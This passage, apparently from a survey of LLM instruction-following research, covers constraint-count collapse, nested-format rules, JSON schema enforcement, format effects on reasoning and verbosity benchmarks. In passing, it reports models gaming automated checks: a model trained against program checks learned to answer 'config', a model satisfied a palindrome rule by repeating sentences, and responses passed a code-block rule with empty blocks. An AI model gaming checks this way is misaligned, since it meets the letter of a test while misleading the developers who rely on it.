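The formula works well if the per-constraint rate is measured on prompts with the same number of constraints. Kutomanov reports that in the experiments by Harada and colleagues, GPT-4o's per-constraint rate was 94% with one constraint and 85% with ten. The first rate predicts that GPT-4o will follow all ten constraints 54% of the time (0.94^10), and the second predicts 20% (0.85^10), which is much closer to the actual 21.3%. Across six models, Harada and colleagues found that multiplying the rates for constraints tested alone missed the ten-constraint result by 34 percentage points on average,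 compared with 2 points for rates measured among ten constraints.

Vasileva's averages fit less neatly. At eight constraints the formula gives 0.41^8 ≈ 0.08%, but 5.7% of responses passed, about 70 times as many.

Part of the reason is that 41% is an average over models with very different scores. GPT-5.5 met 80.2% of constraints at this length, and 0.802^8 is 17.1%. For Llama 3.1 405B, at 43.0%, the same calculation gives about 0.1%. Applying the formula to each of the 15 models and then averaging gives 1.5%, and three quarters of that comes from GPT-5.5.

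Differences between constraint types do not raise the figure by themselves. Suppose models meet half of all constraint types (the easy ones) 90% of the time and the other half (the hard ones) 10% of the time, an average of 50%. In prompts with two randomly chosen constraints, a quarter have two easy ones (81% success), half have one of each (9%) and a quarter have two hard ones (1%). The average success rate is 25%, exactly 0.5². The average would rise to 41% if easy constraints appeared only with easy ones and hard only with hard ones. Vasileva's filter may cause some of this grouping, because it removes combinations that conflict.

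The rest of the gap suggests that failures within a response are linked. GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of constraints in prompts with six. If failures were independent, it would have met all six in 40% of responses, but its half-life of 7 means the real rate was at least 50%. For Claude Opus 4.7 at five constraints, the same calculation gives 33%, and the real rate was again at least 50%.

Vasileva measured these links directly by calculating, for 601 pairs of constraints, a correlation that is 0 if failures are unrelated and 1 if the two always fail together. The average was 0.067, which she describes as near independence. The highest values, around 0.5, were for pairs that depend on the same feature of the text. For instance, a response with the wrong number of sentences fails both the sentence-count and acrostic constraints.

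But even weak correlations add up, because eight constraints form 28 pairs. If every pair had a correlation of 0.067, a standard statistical model (the beta-binomial) would raise the 15-model average from 1.5% to about 2.7%. Responses that fail as a whole, such as refusals, could account for much of what remains.

### Why single constraints get harder

Multiplying pass rates across constraints also explains only part of the collapse. GPT-5.5 met 98.4% of constraints when it had one to follow, and at that rate it would have passed about 88% of prompts with eight. Most of its decline comes from the per-constraint rate itself, which fell from 98.4% to 80.2%. Multiplication doesn't explain that fall, and neither do Vasileva's correlations. Because she compared prompts of the same length, they can show whether two constraints fail together, but not whether an extra constraint makes all the others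 harder.

Kutomanov argues that all the constraints apply to the same text, so each one narrows the ways of satisfying the rest. Harada and colleagues found an extreme case in programming, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a maximum line length 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 2% of the time when there were five others. One of the others was to include a standard license notice, which may well contain long lines. If it does, the failure has more to do with a conflict between those two rules than with the number of rules.

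Kutomanov therefore designed a test in which the rules cannot affect each other. The model receives a meaningless string of words and a list of replacements to make, such as swapping one word for another, and a program checks each replacement. GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model, could handle 37 or 38 rules with 95% of replacements correct, and about half as many when every word in the text needed replacing. This measure is more lenient than Vasileva's, since a model with a 95% chance of making each of 37 independent replacements correctly would get them all right only 15% of the time. Even so, the result suggests that much of the difficulty in her test comes from fitting the constraints into one text, and less from their number alone.

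### When both pass rates are the same

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 22.4% on both pass rates. If every prompt had the same number of constraints, equal rates would mean that each response met all of them or none. Vasileva attributes the match to failed extraction. Models are instructed to put the final answer between two markers, and the program grades only the text between them. If the markers are missing, it grades the entire output, including any reasoning, and most constraints then fail together. DeepSeek used the markers in 73% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose two rates are also close, used them in 47%.

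Missing markers can't explain all of DeepSeek's failures. If they did, it would have passed about 73% of prompts. Truncated answers are another likely cause. Most models had a limit of 4,096 tokens, and a reasoning model can use up much of that before it starts its answer. In a later experiment with a larger limit and no other help, DeepSeek's half-life rose from 3 to 5. Claude Opus 4.7 had ranked tenth with a limit of 4,096 tokens, but ranked second with the 16,384 it was given in the main test. The ranking therefore partly reflects each model's token limit.

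The two rates may also match by coincidence, because they weight prompts differently. The overall per-constraint rate counts a prompt with nine constraints nine times, while the all-constraints rate counts it once. Suppose a model passes a prompt with one constraint and meets four of nine in another. Its all-constraints rate is 1/2 and its per-constraint rate is 5/10, so the rates match even though the second response only partly succeeded.

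Vasileva introduced the markers to fix a problem she found when auditing the 30-constraint version. About 10% of recorded failures were questionable, most often because a model had followed a rule and then broken it in a comment. For example, a model might write a response without the letter "j" and then add a note saying it had avoided "j". Such errors matter more in long prompts because they also compound across constraints. If a checker wrongly fails 2% of correct results, a perfect model will pass only 78% of prompts with twelve constraints.

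The checks can also be too lenient. Among responses that passed a rule to include code blocks, 82.4% contained empty ones. Another rule required the sequence of sentence lengths, counted in words, to be the same forwards and backwards. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted, counted and revised, but failed because it was off by one word in two places. Llama 3.1 405B passed by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order. As with the one-word answers on IFBench, the test doesn't measure the quality of the response.

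### Planning, self-correction and retries

Vasileva tried three remedies, each on three models.

- **Planning.** Asking a model to plan before writing made no consistent difference. GPT-5.5's half-life fell from 8 to 7, compared with a control that had the same token limit.
- **Self-correction.** A second pass, in which the model checked and revised its own response, raised DeepSeek's all-constraints rate by 11.5 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by 3.7. Claude Opus 4.7 did not improve.
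- **Retries.** Models wrote five responses to each prompt, and the prompt counted as passed if any of them met every constraint. This raised the half-life of Claude Opus 4.6 from 3 to 5.

If the five attempts were independent, a model with a success rate *p* would pass 1 − (1 − *p*)^5 of prompts, so a rate of 20% would become 67%. The largest observed gains were 22 to 24 points, less than half of the 51 to 54 that this formula predicts. The models kept failing the same prompts, some of which may have no solution. Retries help only users who have a program to pick out the successful response.

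Rearranging the rules doesn't reliably improve compliance either. In Vasileva's test, a constraint's position in the list made almost no difference. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models with 160 rules, placed either in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, or in the user's message. Moving the rules to the user's message raised Claude Haiku's compliance by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7.

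Splitting up the work shows more promise, at least for code. *SWE-IF* (2025) reports that models followed instructions better when they received them one at a time and edited their code after each one than when they had to satisfy them all in one attempt. Longer conversations can still be difficult. On *ComplexIF* (2026), where constraints build up over several turns, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint in 48.4% of the program-checked tasks, and the average over 14 models was 25.1%.

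### IFHierBench: rules for parts of a response

All of Vasileva's constraints apply to the whole response, but in practice a rule often covers only one section or field. Mao and Chen (2026), in *IFHierBench*, examined 606 prompt templates that specified an output format, all from public software projects, and found that 68% had at least one requirement nested inside another.

The test has 600 prompts, with 150 at each of four depths, and uses 35 types of constraint. At depth 0, a rule covers the whole response, such as a requirement to write a poem only in lowercase. At depth 1, a rule might cover the text under one heading. At depth 3, it might cover the second item of a list inside a field inside another field.

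One example asks for a news brief as a JSON object with two fields. The "headline" must include "report" and "policy" and be at most 60 characters long, and "bullets" must be a list of three items of up to 15 words each. The checker reads the object, finds each field, and then applies the rules for that field. A checker that searched the entire response would accept "policy" even if it appeared outside the headline. If the outer object is missing or unreadable, every rule inside it fails.

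These are the all-constraints pass rates for the seven models:

| Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.7% | 49.3% | 43.3% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% | 42.0% | 28.0% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.7% | 38.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 63.3% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.0% | 5.3% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.0% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
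| Qwen 3.6 35B | 48.7% | 7.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 ran with high reasoning effort, which probably accounts for some of their lead. Every model dropped by at least 36 points between depth 0 and depth 1. Mao and Chen suggest that training data contains mostly flat lists of rules.

The number of rules also increases with depth. The sample prompt at depth 0 has one rule and the one at depth 3 has about six, and Mao and Chen report no comparison that holds the number of rules constant. GPT-5.5's per-constraint rate helps to separate the two effects. It fell from 95.2% at depth 0 to 59.8% at depth 1, then stayed at 59.7% at depth 2 and rose to 66.9% at depth 3. So the first level of nesting lowered compliance, but the later decline in the model's all-constraints rate could come from the larger number of rules alone.

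For Gemini 3 Flash, the per-constraint rate kept falling, from 43.9% at depth 1 to 7.9% at depth 3. Over the whole test it was 24.1%, lower than the all-constraints rate of 33.2%. This can happen because prompts with many constraints weigh more in the per-constraint rate, and one mistake in an outer container fails everything inside it. It would be impossible if every prompt had the same number of constraints.

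## JSON schemas: output that software must be able to read

Fixed data formats are the strictest kind of instruction because one stray sentence before the data can stop the program that reads it. By contrast, a person who asks for three paragraphs and gets four can still read the answer. Developers depend on these formats whenever a model fills in a database record or sends a command to other software. The usual format is JSON, which writes data as field names and values inside curly braces.

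A schema is a formal description of the fields and data types that an output must have. This invented one describes a parcel:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "recipient": {"type": "string"},
    "weight_kg": {"type": "number"}
  },
  "required": ["recipient", "weight_kg"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

It requires a recipient, written as text, and a weight, written as a number, and it allows no other fields. Suppose a model receives this schema with the note "Ana's parcel weighs 3 kg and Ben's weighs 5 kg", and has to return the record for Ana. Here are four possible responses:

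| Response | Parses as JSON | Fits the schema | Values right, to a human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{"recipient": "Ana", "weight_kg": 3}` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `{"recipient": "Ana", "weight_kg": 5}` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `Here is the record: {"recipient": "Ana", "weight_kg": 3}` | No | No | Yes |
| `{"recipient": "Ana", "weight_kg": 3` | No | No | Yes |

Parsing a response means reading it as data under the rules of JSON, and a missing brace is enough to prevent that. A response can also parse without fitting the schema. If the model puts the 3 in quotation marks, the result is valid JSON, but the weight is now text instead of a number.

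The response with the wrong weight is the most dangerous of the four because a weight of 5 passes both automatic checks and goes into the database, whereas a missing brace causes an error that someone will notice.

### How constrained decoding works

The simplest remedy for a bad format is to check each response and ask again if it fails. A case study on the JSON Schema project's website calls this expensive, slow and unreliable, since no number of retries guarantees success. Constrained decoding instead blocks invalid tokens while the model is writing. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes the process:

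1. Before the model starts, software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts are valid.
2. At each step, the software works out which tokens the grammar allows next, given the text so far. At the start of the parcel record, an opening brace is valid and "Here" is not.
3. The software masks all other tokens by setting their probability to zero, and the model chooses from the rest.
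4. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process until the object is complete.

Let *p*(*t*) be the model's probability for token *t*, and let *v*(*t*) be 1 if the grammar allows that token and 0 if it does not. The new probability is

*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) *v*(*t*) / Σᵤ *p*(*u*) *v*(*u*)

Suppose the model is about to write the weight in the parcel record. It gives a probability of 50% to a quotation mark (to begin "3 kg"), 30% to 3 and 20% to 5. The grammar forbids the quotation mark, so the probability of 3 rises to 60% and the probability of 5 to 40%. The mask guarantees that the weight is a number, but 3 remains 1.5 times as likely as 5, whichever is correct.

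In August 2024, OpenAI reported that a GPT-4 model from 2023 scored under 40% on its own test of complex schemas. A new version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to understand schemas, scored 93%, and constrained decoding raised that to 100%.

The guarantee covers only the form of the output, and it has exceptions. As OpenAI notes, the model may refuse the request or reach its token limit before finishing the object, and the service supports only part of the schema language. A schema can also force a model to invent values. BoundaryML's *structured outputs create false confidence* gives the example of receipt-reading software that is given a picture of an elephant. If the schema has only fields for a receipt, the model has no valid way to report the problem. Developers can reduce this risk by allowing empty values. In one OpenAI example, a task's due date can be "null" if the meeting notes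 don't give one.

Masking can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe a hypothetical model that is about to write "89,000" where the schema requires a number. JSON numbers can't contain commas, so the mask blocks the comma, and the model might then add too many zeros and produce 890000.

### JSONSchemaBench: which schemas can engines enforce?

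An engine is the software that applies the mask. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 real schemas, from short descriptions of functions to long configuration files, and tested six engines on most of them. They measured three things:

- **Declared coverage** is the share of schemas that the engine accepts without an error.
- **Empirical coverage** is the share for which the output then fits the schema.
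- **Compliance rate** is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage, so it estimates how far a user can trust an engine that has accepted a schema.

These are the results for two groups of schemas from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The easy schemas have 10 to 30 fields and the hard ones have 100 to 500.

| Engine | Easy: declared | Easy: empirical | Hard: declared | Hard: empirical | Hard: compliance |
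|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model alone) | 100% | 65% | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| Guidance | 90% | 86% | 60% | 41% | 69% |
| Llamacpp | 85% | 75% | 61% | 39% | 63% |
| XGrammar | 91% | 79% | 69% | 28% | 41% |
| Outlines | 86% | 59% | 47% | 3% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 30% | 29% | 9% | 9% | 100% |

OpenAI's engine rejected most schemas, but its output almost always conformed to the ones it accepted. Google's Gemini accepted even fewer, 8% of the easy schemas and under 1% of the hard ones. The open engines accepted far more but failed more often. Outlines failed mainly by exceeding the time limits, which Geng and colleagues set at 40 seconds to prepare each schema and 40 seconds to generate the output.

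An engine can also accept a schema and then enforce only part of it. On a separate suite of 45 schema features, XGrammar let through some invalid data for 38 features, while Guidance did so for one. But XGrammar rejected schemas for only 3 features, compared with 25 for Guidance. An engine that lets invalid data through may still produce valid output most of the time, but only because the model follows the schema on its own.

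The ranking warrants some caution. The open engines ran with a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, so their empirical coverage isn't comparable with that of OpenAI and Google. Geng and colleagues released the benchmark through the code repository of the Guidance project, whose engine ranked first. The results date from January 2025, and engines may have improved since.

### Valid records with wrong values

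JSONSchemaBench mostly measures form. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, also checked the values. They gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the response with a reference answer:

value accuracy = reference values matched exactly / all reference values

A response that doesn't fit the schema scores zero. These are some of the results on 5,000 text records, with more weight on complex schemas:

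| Model | Fits the schema | Value accuracy | Whole record right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 97.4% | 82.8% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.97% | 82.5% | 48.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.3% | 82.2% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.4% | 80.9% | 45.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.8% | 69.3% | 37.6% |

GPT-5.4 almost never broke the schema but got fewer than half of the records entirely right. Format was the bigger weakness for GPT-OSS-20B. Dividing its value accuracy by its share of valid responses gives about 81%, close to GPT-5.4's 82.5%. *LLMStructBench* (2026) also scores validity and extraction accuracy separately, and Singh and colleagues cite it as further evidence that wrong values persist in valid output.

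The scores probably overstate the errors. "United States" is marked wrong if the reference has "American", and a correct list is marked wrong if its order differs. One sample schema, for a question about whether two film directors share a nationality, has a free-text field called "reasoning". A response that worded the explanation differently but got everything else right would score 5/6, or 83%. Such mismatches can't affect every record, since the best model got more than half of them completely right, but they make a perfect score unrealistic. Singh and colleagues also switched off reasoning where they could, and the test predates the current leading models.

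Some errors are real and hard to spot. For example, one model returned a product's target age as "25 to 35" when the meeting transcript gave it as 15 to 35. Without constrained decoding, no model exceeded 23.7% value accuracy on meeting transcripts, which are long, although most models' output still fitted the schema at least 80% of the time. Constrained decoding made little difference, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's value accuracy from 23.7% to 27.0% and lowering GPT-5.4's from 18.0% to 17.3%.

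Singh and colleagues' company appears to have built Interfaze-Beta, one of the tested models, which came fifth on text. The most important finding here doesn't depend on Interfaze-Beta's rank, because every model's value accuracy was well below its schema validity.

### The dispute over format and reasoning

In extraction, the answer is already in the text. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that a format did more harm when the model had to work the answer out. They tested five models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and on two puzzles in which the model had to give the last letters of several names or track objects as people swapped them.

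Claude 3 Haiku solved 86.5% of the arithmetic problems in plain text but only 23.4% when the prompt specified a JSON schema. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 76.0% to 49.3%. When sorting texts into categories, models often did at least as well in JSON as in plain text, perhaps because JSON limited the possible answers.

Some of these losses have simple explanations. On the last-letter puzzle, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON responses always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model gave its answer before doing any reasoning. Claude 3 Haiku's JSON responses to the arithmetic problems failed to parse 60% of the time, which alone would reduce a score of 86.5% to about 35%. Tam and colleagues argue that parsing can't be the main cause overall, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash had almost no parsing errors.

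In November 2024, .txt, a company that develops software for constrained decoding, published a rebuttal. Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, objected that the plain and structured conditions had used different prompts. One of the JSON prompts told the model "You must use the tool" without naming a tool, a schema or even JSON. Kurt rewrote the prompts and reran the tests on Llama 3 8B:

| Task | Unconstrained | Constrained |
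|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 77% | 78% |
| Last letters | 73% | 77% |
| Swapped objects | 41% | 44% |

These gains are small. Four points on the last-letter test is six of its 150 questions. Kurt also tested a narrower question than Tam and colleagues did. According to a later replication, Kurt's prompts for two of the three tasks requested JSON in both conditions, so the comparison measured only the effect of the mask, not that of asking for JSON. Geng and colleagues reused Kurt's prompts with Llama 3.1 8B and also found small gains, up to about four points on arithmetic.

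That replication, Castillo's *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), used prose prompts for the unconstrained condition. Llama 3 8B still did about as well with JSON as without it, but GPT-4o mini did worse with JSON on one of three tasks. On swapped objects, it scored 95.1% in prose and 89.8% with constrained JSON, and the gap grew to 27 points when the prompt included three worked examples. The formats were about equal on the other two tasks.

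### The 2026 replications

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) is the largest replication. It defines the format tax as a model's accuracy in free text minus its accuracy in a required format, and measures it for ten models and four formats on mathematics, science and logic. It also compares results from the same format-requesting prompt with and without constrained decoding, which separates the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it.

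For the six open models, requesting the format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and the mask lowered them by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 already showed it before any masking.

Three of the four closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost nothing on average when the prompt requested a format but no mask enforced it. In rare cases, the mask itself can still severely hurt performance. When Lee and colleagues forced GPT-5.4 nano to write XML, another data format, its mathematics score fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". The same model did fine with constrained JSON.

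Lee and colleagues suggest that formats cut reasoning short. In 71% of about 110,000 comparisons, the formatted response was shorter than the free-form one. Models were most likely to go from a correct answer to a wrong one when the format changed the response's length most, in either direction.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found much larger losses on 100 hard mathematics problems. Fan added a control in which the prompt asked for the same content as the JSON schema, but in prose:

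| Model | Brief prompt | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Lee and colleagues found no loss for Claude Haiku 4.5, which seems to contradict Fan's result, but their schema had only two fields, for reasoning and answer. Fan's also had fields for the known values, the approach and a check of each step. Many of Haiku's responses hit the token limit before they reached the answer, and Fan attributes most of the loss to that. GPT-4o mini's result is better evidence of a real effect, because the model still lost 28 points when Fan quadrupled the token limit and no response was cut off.

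Fan argues that a format hurts performance when the problem leaves a model little "spare capacity". The theory is hard to test, because Sonnet and Haiku were equally accurate without the format and only their results with JSON showed which had capacity to spare. Fan's evidence that even the strongest models are affected is weak. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on competition problems fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, a net loss of 7 of 133 problems. Fan also cites a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

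The largest losses reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* are not good evidence about reasoning, because unequal prompts, parsing errors and misplaced answer fields explain too much of them. A smaller loss remains for open and older models. It comes mainly from asking for the format, so Kurt was largely right that the mask is not to blame, and Tam and colleagues were right that the request can reduce accuracy. Newer closed models seem to handle simple schemas without losing accuracy, but too few have been tested to generalize.

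All sides agree that leaving models room to reason is important. When Fan forced GPT-4o mini to answer through a function call, the model wrote no reasoning and scored 10%. Tam and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Fan all had models answer freely first and convert the answer afterwards, which recovered most of the loss. Lee and colleagues' version significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in 2, but it required a second request to the model.

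### When the scorer misses a right answer

Tests of mathematics or knowledge usually use a short program to extract the final answer from each response. If the model gives a right answer in a form the program can't read, the program marks it wrong, and a format failure looks like a lack of ability. The answer markers in the Constraint Saturation Evaluation caused a similar problem.

Lee and colleagues found this in their own results. Their extraction program rejected "10%" where the reference was "10", and "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" where it was "3,5,7". It wrongly rejected 3.3% of free-text responses, 4.4% of JSON responses and 10.5% of responses in Markdown, a simple system for marking headings and bold text. When a judge model compared the answers instead, the average format tax in mathematics fell from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the original effect had come from the extraction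 program.

The error can also go the other way and penalize free text. Kurt took one set of recorded prose responses from the study by Tam and colleagues and scored it in three ways:

| Method of extraction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One strict text pattern | 35% |
| Judge model, as in the original study | 57% |
| Several looser text patterns | 61% |

The strict pattern missed answers such as "e-S-S-E" for "ESSE". The responses were identical in all three rows, so the choice of scorer alone changed the result by 26 points, more than most of the disputed format effects. A few hand-written patterns did better than the judge model that Tam and colleagues had called a "perfect text parser".

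A lenient scorer would give full marks to the parcel record with "Here is the record:" in front of it, which is fair in a test of knowledge but misleading in a test of whether software can use the output. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting validity and correctness separately. In the open models, constrained decoding raised the share of valid responses from 55.7% to 92.2%, while the share of correct answers fell from 57.3% to 55.7%.

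## YapBench and LIFEBench: unneeded text and requested lengths

Models often add far more unneeded text than a short phrase like "Here is the record:", which a human reader can skip. YapBench measures how much models write beyond what a simple request needs when the user hasn't specified a length. LIFEBench measures how closely models keep to a length the user has specified.

### How YapBench measures excess length

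Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, built YapBench from 304 English prompts that need only a very short answer:

- **Unclear inputs (60 prompts).** Examples are "help", a row of emoji, or the number 42 with no question. A short request for clarification is enough, or an acknowledgment such as "You're welcome."
- **Factual questions (126 prompts).** These have one stable answer, such as a capital city or a chemical symbol.
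- **One-line coding tasks (118 prompts).** One of these asks for the command that counts the lines in a file.

For each prompt, the researchers wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest response that is still correct, clear and enough for a typical user. If *L* is the length of a model's response in characters and *B* is the length of the minimal sufficient answer, then

excess length = max(0, *L* − *B*)

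For the prompt "Who wrote 1984?", the minimal sufficient answer is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters including the space. These invented responses would score as follows:

| Response | Characters | Excess length |
|---|---|---|
| George Orwell | 13 | 0 |
| Orwell | 6 | 0 |
| Aldous Huxley | 13 | 0 |
| George Orwell wrote 1984. | 25 | 12 |
| The novel 1984 was written by George Orwell and published in 1949. | 66 | 53 |

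"Orwell" gets no bonus for being shorter than the minimal answer, because the score can't go below zero. "Aldous Huxley" gets a perfect score because YapBench doesn't check whether answers are right.

A model's score in each category is its median excess length, so a few very long responses have little effect on it. The overall score, called the YapIndex, is the unweighted average of the three medians. GPT-5's medians were 272.5 characters on unclear inputs, 8.5 on factual questions and 21 on coding tasks, so its index is (272.5 + 8.5 + 21) / 3 = 100.7.

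The prompts don't ask for brevity, and the researchers used no system prompt, so the test measures a model's default behavior. They didn't count Markdown symbols or any reasoning that a service reports separately from the answer.

### Where models write too much

Borisov and colleagues tested 76 configurations of 62 models, counting some models twice because they ran with and without reasoning. These are some of the results, in characters:

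| Model | Unclear inputs | Factual questions | Coding tasks | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 27 | 263 | 4 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 | 539.8 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

GLM-4.5 ranked last, with an index 63 times that of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which ranked first. GLM-4.5's index has a margin of error of about 487 characters, but even the model ranked just above it had an index 41 times that of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

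The index hides large differences between categories. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 have almost the same overall score, but most of Grok's extra text is in factual answers, while most of GPT-5's is in responses to unclear inputs. The similarity in their scores also depends on weighting the categories equally. If categories were weighted by their number of prompts, GPT-5 would score 65.5 and Grok 115.9.

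In one sample response, the prompt was only "42", and Gemini 3 Flash wrote about *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the element molybdenum, rainbows and the baseball player Jackie Robinson before it asked what the user wanted. In another, the user asked for the Git command that shows the status of a project, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the command and then added a page of sample output and variations.

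The most concise model dates from 2023, but newer models are only slightly wordier on average. Among 57 models with known release dates, the correlation between date and index was 0.21, so date accounts for about 4% of the variation. Reasoning had no consistent effect on how wordy the visible answer was. It hardly changed the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, lowered DeepSeek V3.2's from 426.2 to 215.0, and raised Qwen Plus's from 267.3 to 800.3. The published table ends with models from late 2025, and Borisov and colleagues keep a live leaderboard for newer ones.

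### Who decides what is enough?

The researchers decided what was sufficient by reviewing the answers among themselves. They rewrote or dropped prompts on which reviewers kept disagreeing, but they don't report how often reviewers agreed. This hardly matters for questions about capital cities, but it matters more for a message like "help", where some users would prefer a few suggestions to the question "What do you need help with?"

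The printed examples also contain some slips. The minimal answer to a question about the freezing point of water is "0°C" in one place and "0" in another. This two-character difference doesn't matter for GLM-4.5's score, but it is almost a quarter of GPT-5's median on factual questions. One coding prompt is a line of Java with no request, so a sufficient answer is hard to define.

A more serious objection is that YapBench counts all extra text as excess, including text that helps the reader. When asked for the world's largest desert, Gemini 3 Pro answered Antarctica and explained that deserts are defined by low precipitation. Without that explanation, a user who expected the Sahara might think the answer was a mistake. The rules for coding tasks allow exactly one line, so a model asked for a command that deletes files would also be penalized for warning that the deletion is permanent. A median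 of 20 or 50 extra characters is therefore not clearly a fault, though a median of 1,000 is much harder to defend.

Extra text also gives a model more chances to be wrong. Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury as the smallest planet, but then claimed that Pluto has a larger diameter, even though the same response gave Mercury's diameter as 4,879 km and Pluto's as 2,377 km. YapBench records the length of this addition but not the error.

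Borisov and colleagues left out correctness because they wanted to isolate length, and because almost any model can answer questions this easy. Separating the two is sensible, since a combined score could give a long correct answer and a short wrong one the same mark. But without a correctness check, a model could score well by being curt. A program that replied "?" to every prompt would have a perfect index of zero. No real model does this, but using the index as a training reward might push a model in that direction, much as one model learned to answer "config" on IFBench when it was trained against program checks. Checking correctness would prevent the worst of this. Borisov and colleagues plan to add prompts that need a detailed answer, so that a model can't do well by always being brief.

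The choice of characters as the unit is easier to justify. Each company's models split text into tokens differently, so token counts aren't comparable between them. But companies charge by the token, so the researchers also estimate what the extra text costs:

cost of excess = excess tokens × price per token

At end-of-2025 prices, Gemini 2.5 Pro's unneeded text cost the most, at $2.71 per 1,000 prompts. GPT-4 was the third most concise model on the main index, but its tokens were expensive, so its unneeded text still cost $1.39, among the ten highest.

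### Wordy answers and wrong answers

Before YapBench, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, studied models that gave long answers even when told to be brief. They called this verbosity compensation, by analogy with people who talk around a question when they are unsure. They tested 14 models on five sets of questions, mostly about long documents, with reference answers of at most three words. They prompted the models to be as concise as possible and counted a response as verbose if it was longer than three tokens.

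GPT-4o gave verbose responses to 29.4% of the questions on average, but the rate ranged from 15.0% on general-knowledge questions to 50.4% on questions about books and film scripts. Llama 3 70B had the lowest average, 13.6%.

The researchers then read verbose responses that were at least partly wrong, and found five types of padding:

| Type | Question | Right answer | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
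| Ambiguity | What is the size of the dataset? | 3029 | It is very large |
| Repeating the question | Which genus has more species, Dracula or Pistacia? | Dracula | Pistacia has more species |
| Listing several answers | What costumes are the teenagers forced to wear? | Bunny costumes | Pig, donkey, rabbit |
| Extra detail | Which NFL player has run 40 yards in the shortest time? | Jakeem Grant | Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds |
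| Extra formatting | What types of activities occur? | Alleged phenomena | "Disappearances folklore", in quotation marks |

These types come only from responses with errors, so they may not describe the padding around correct answers. The background facts that models add on YapBench are closest to the "extra detail" type.

Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy by recall, the share of the words in the reference answer that also appear in the response. Concise responses scored 12 percentage points higher than verbose ones on average, and higher in 63 of the 70 combinations of model and question set. Extra words don't lower recall, and a longer response has more chances to include the right ones, so the measure if anything favors verbose responses.

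The researchers also measured uncertainty in four models and found that it rose with the length of the response. When uncertainty was high, the model spread its probabilities over many possible first tokens and often chose a safe one, such as a word from the question. A sentence usually can't end there, so the model had to keep writing.

None of this shows that padding causes mistakes, since a hard question could make a model both wordier and more likely to be wrong. One experiment in the study provides some evidence for this explanation. Whenever Gemma 2 9B gave a verbose response, the researchers replaced it with Gemini 1.5 Pro's response to the same question. If the two models had padded their answers independently, about 7.5% of the final responses would have been verbose. In fact 11.6% were, so the models tended to pad their answers to the same questions.

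Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, though. Few models could be unsure of the answers to YapBench's easy factual questions, yet many still add hundreds of characters. Another likely cause is training on the preferences of judges who favor longer answers. YapBench also measures how much text a model adds, whereas the earlier study recorded only whether a response exceeded three tokens.

Both tests need questions with very short answers. Borisov and colleagues describe a later metric, ConCISE, that works on longer responses. It uses a model to compress a response in several ways and a judge model to check that nothing important is missing. The result depends on which models are used.

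### LIFEBench: how close is the response to the requested length?

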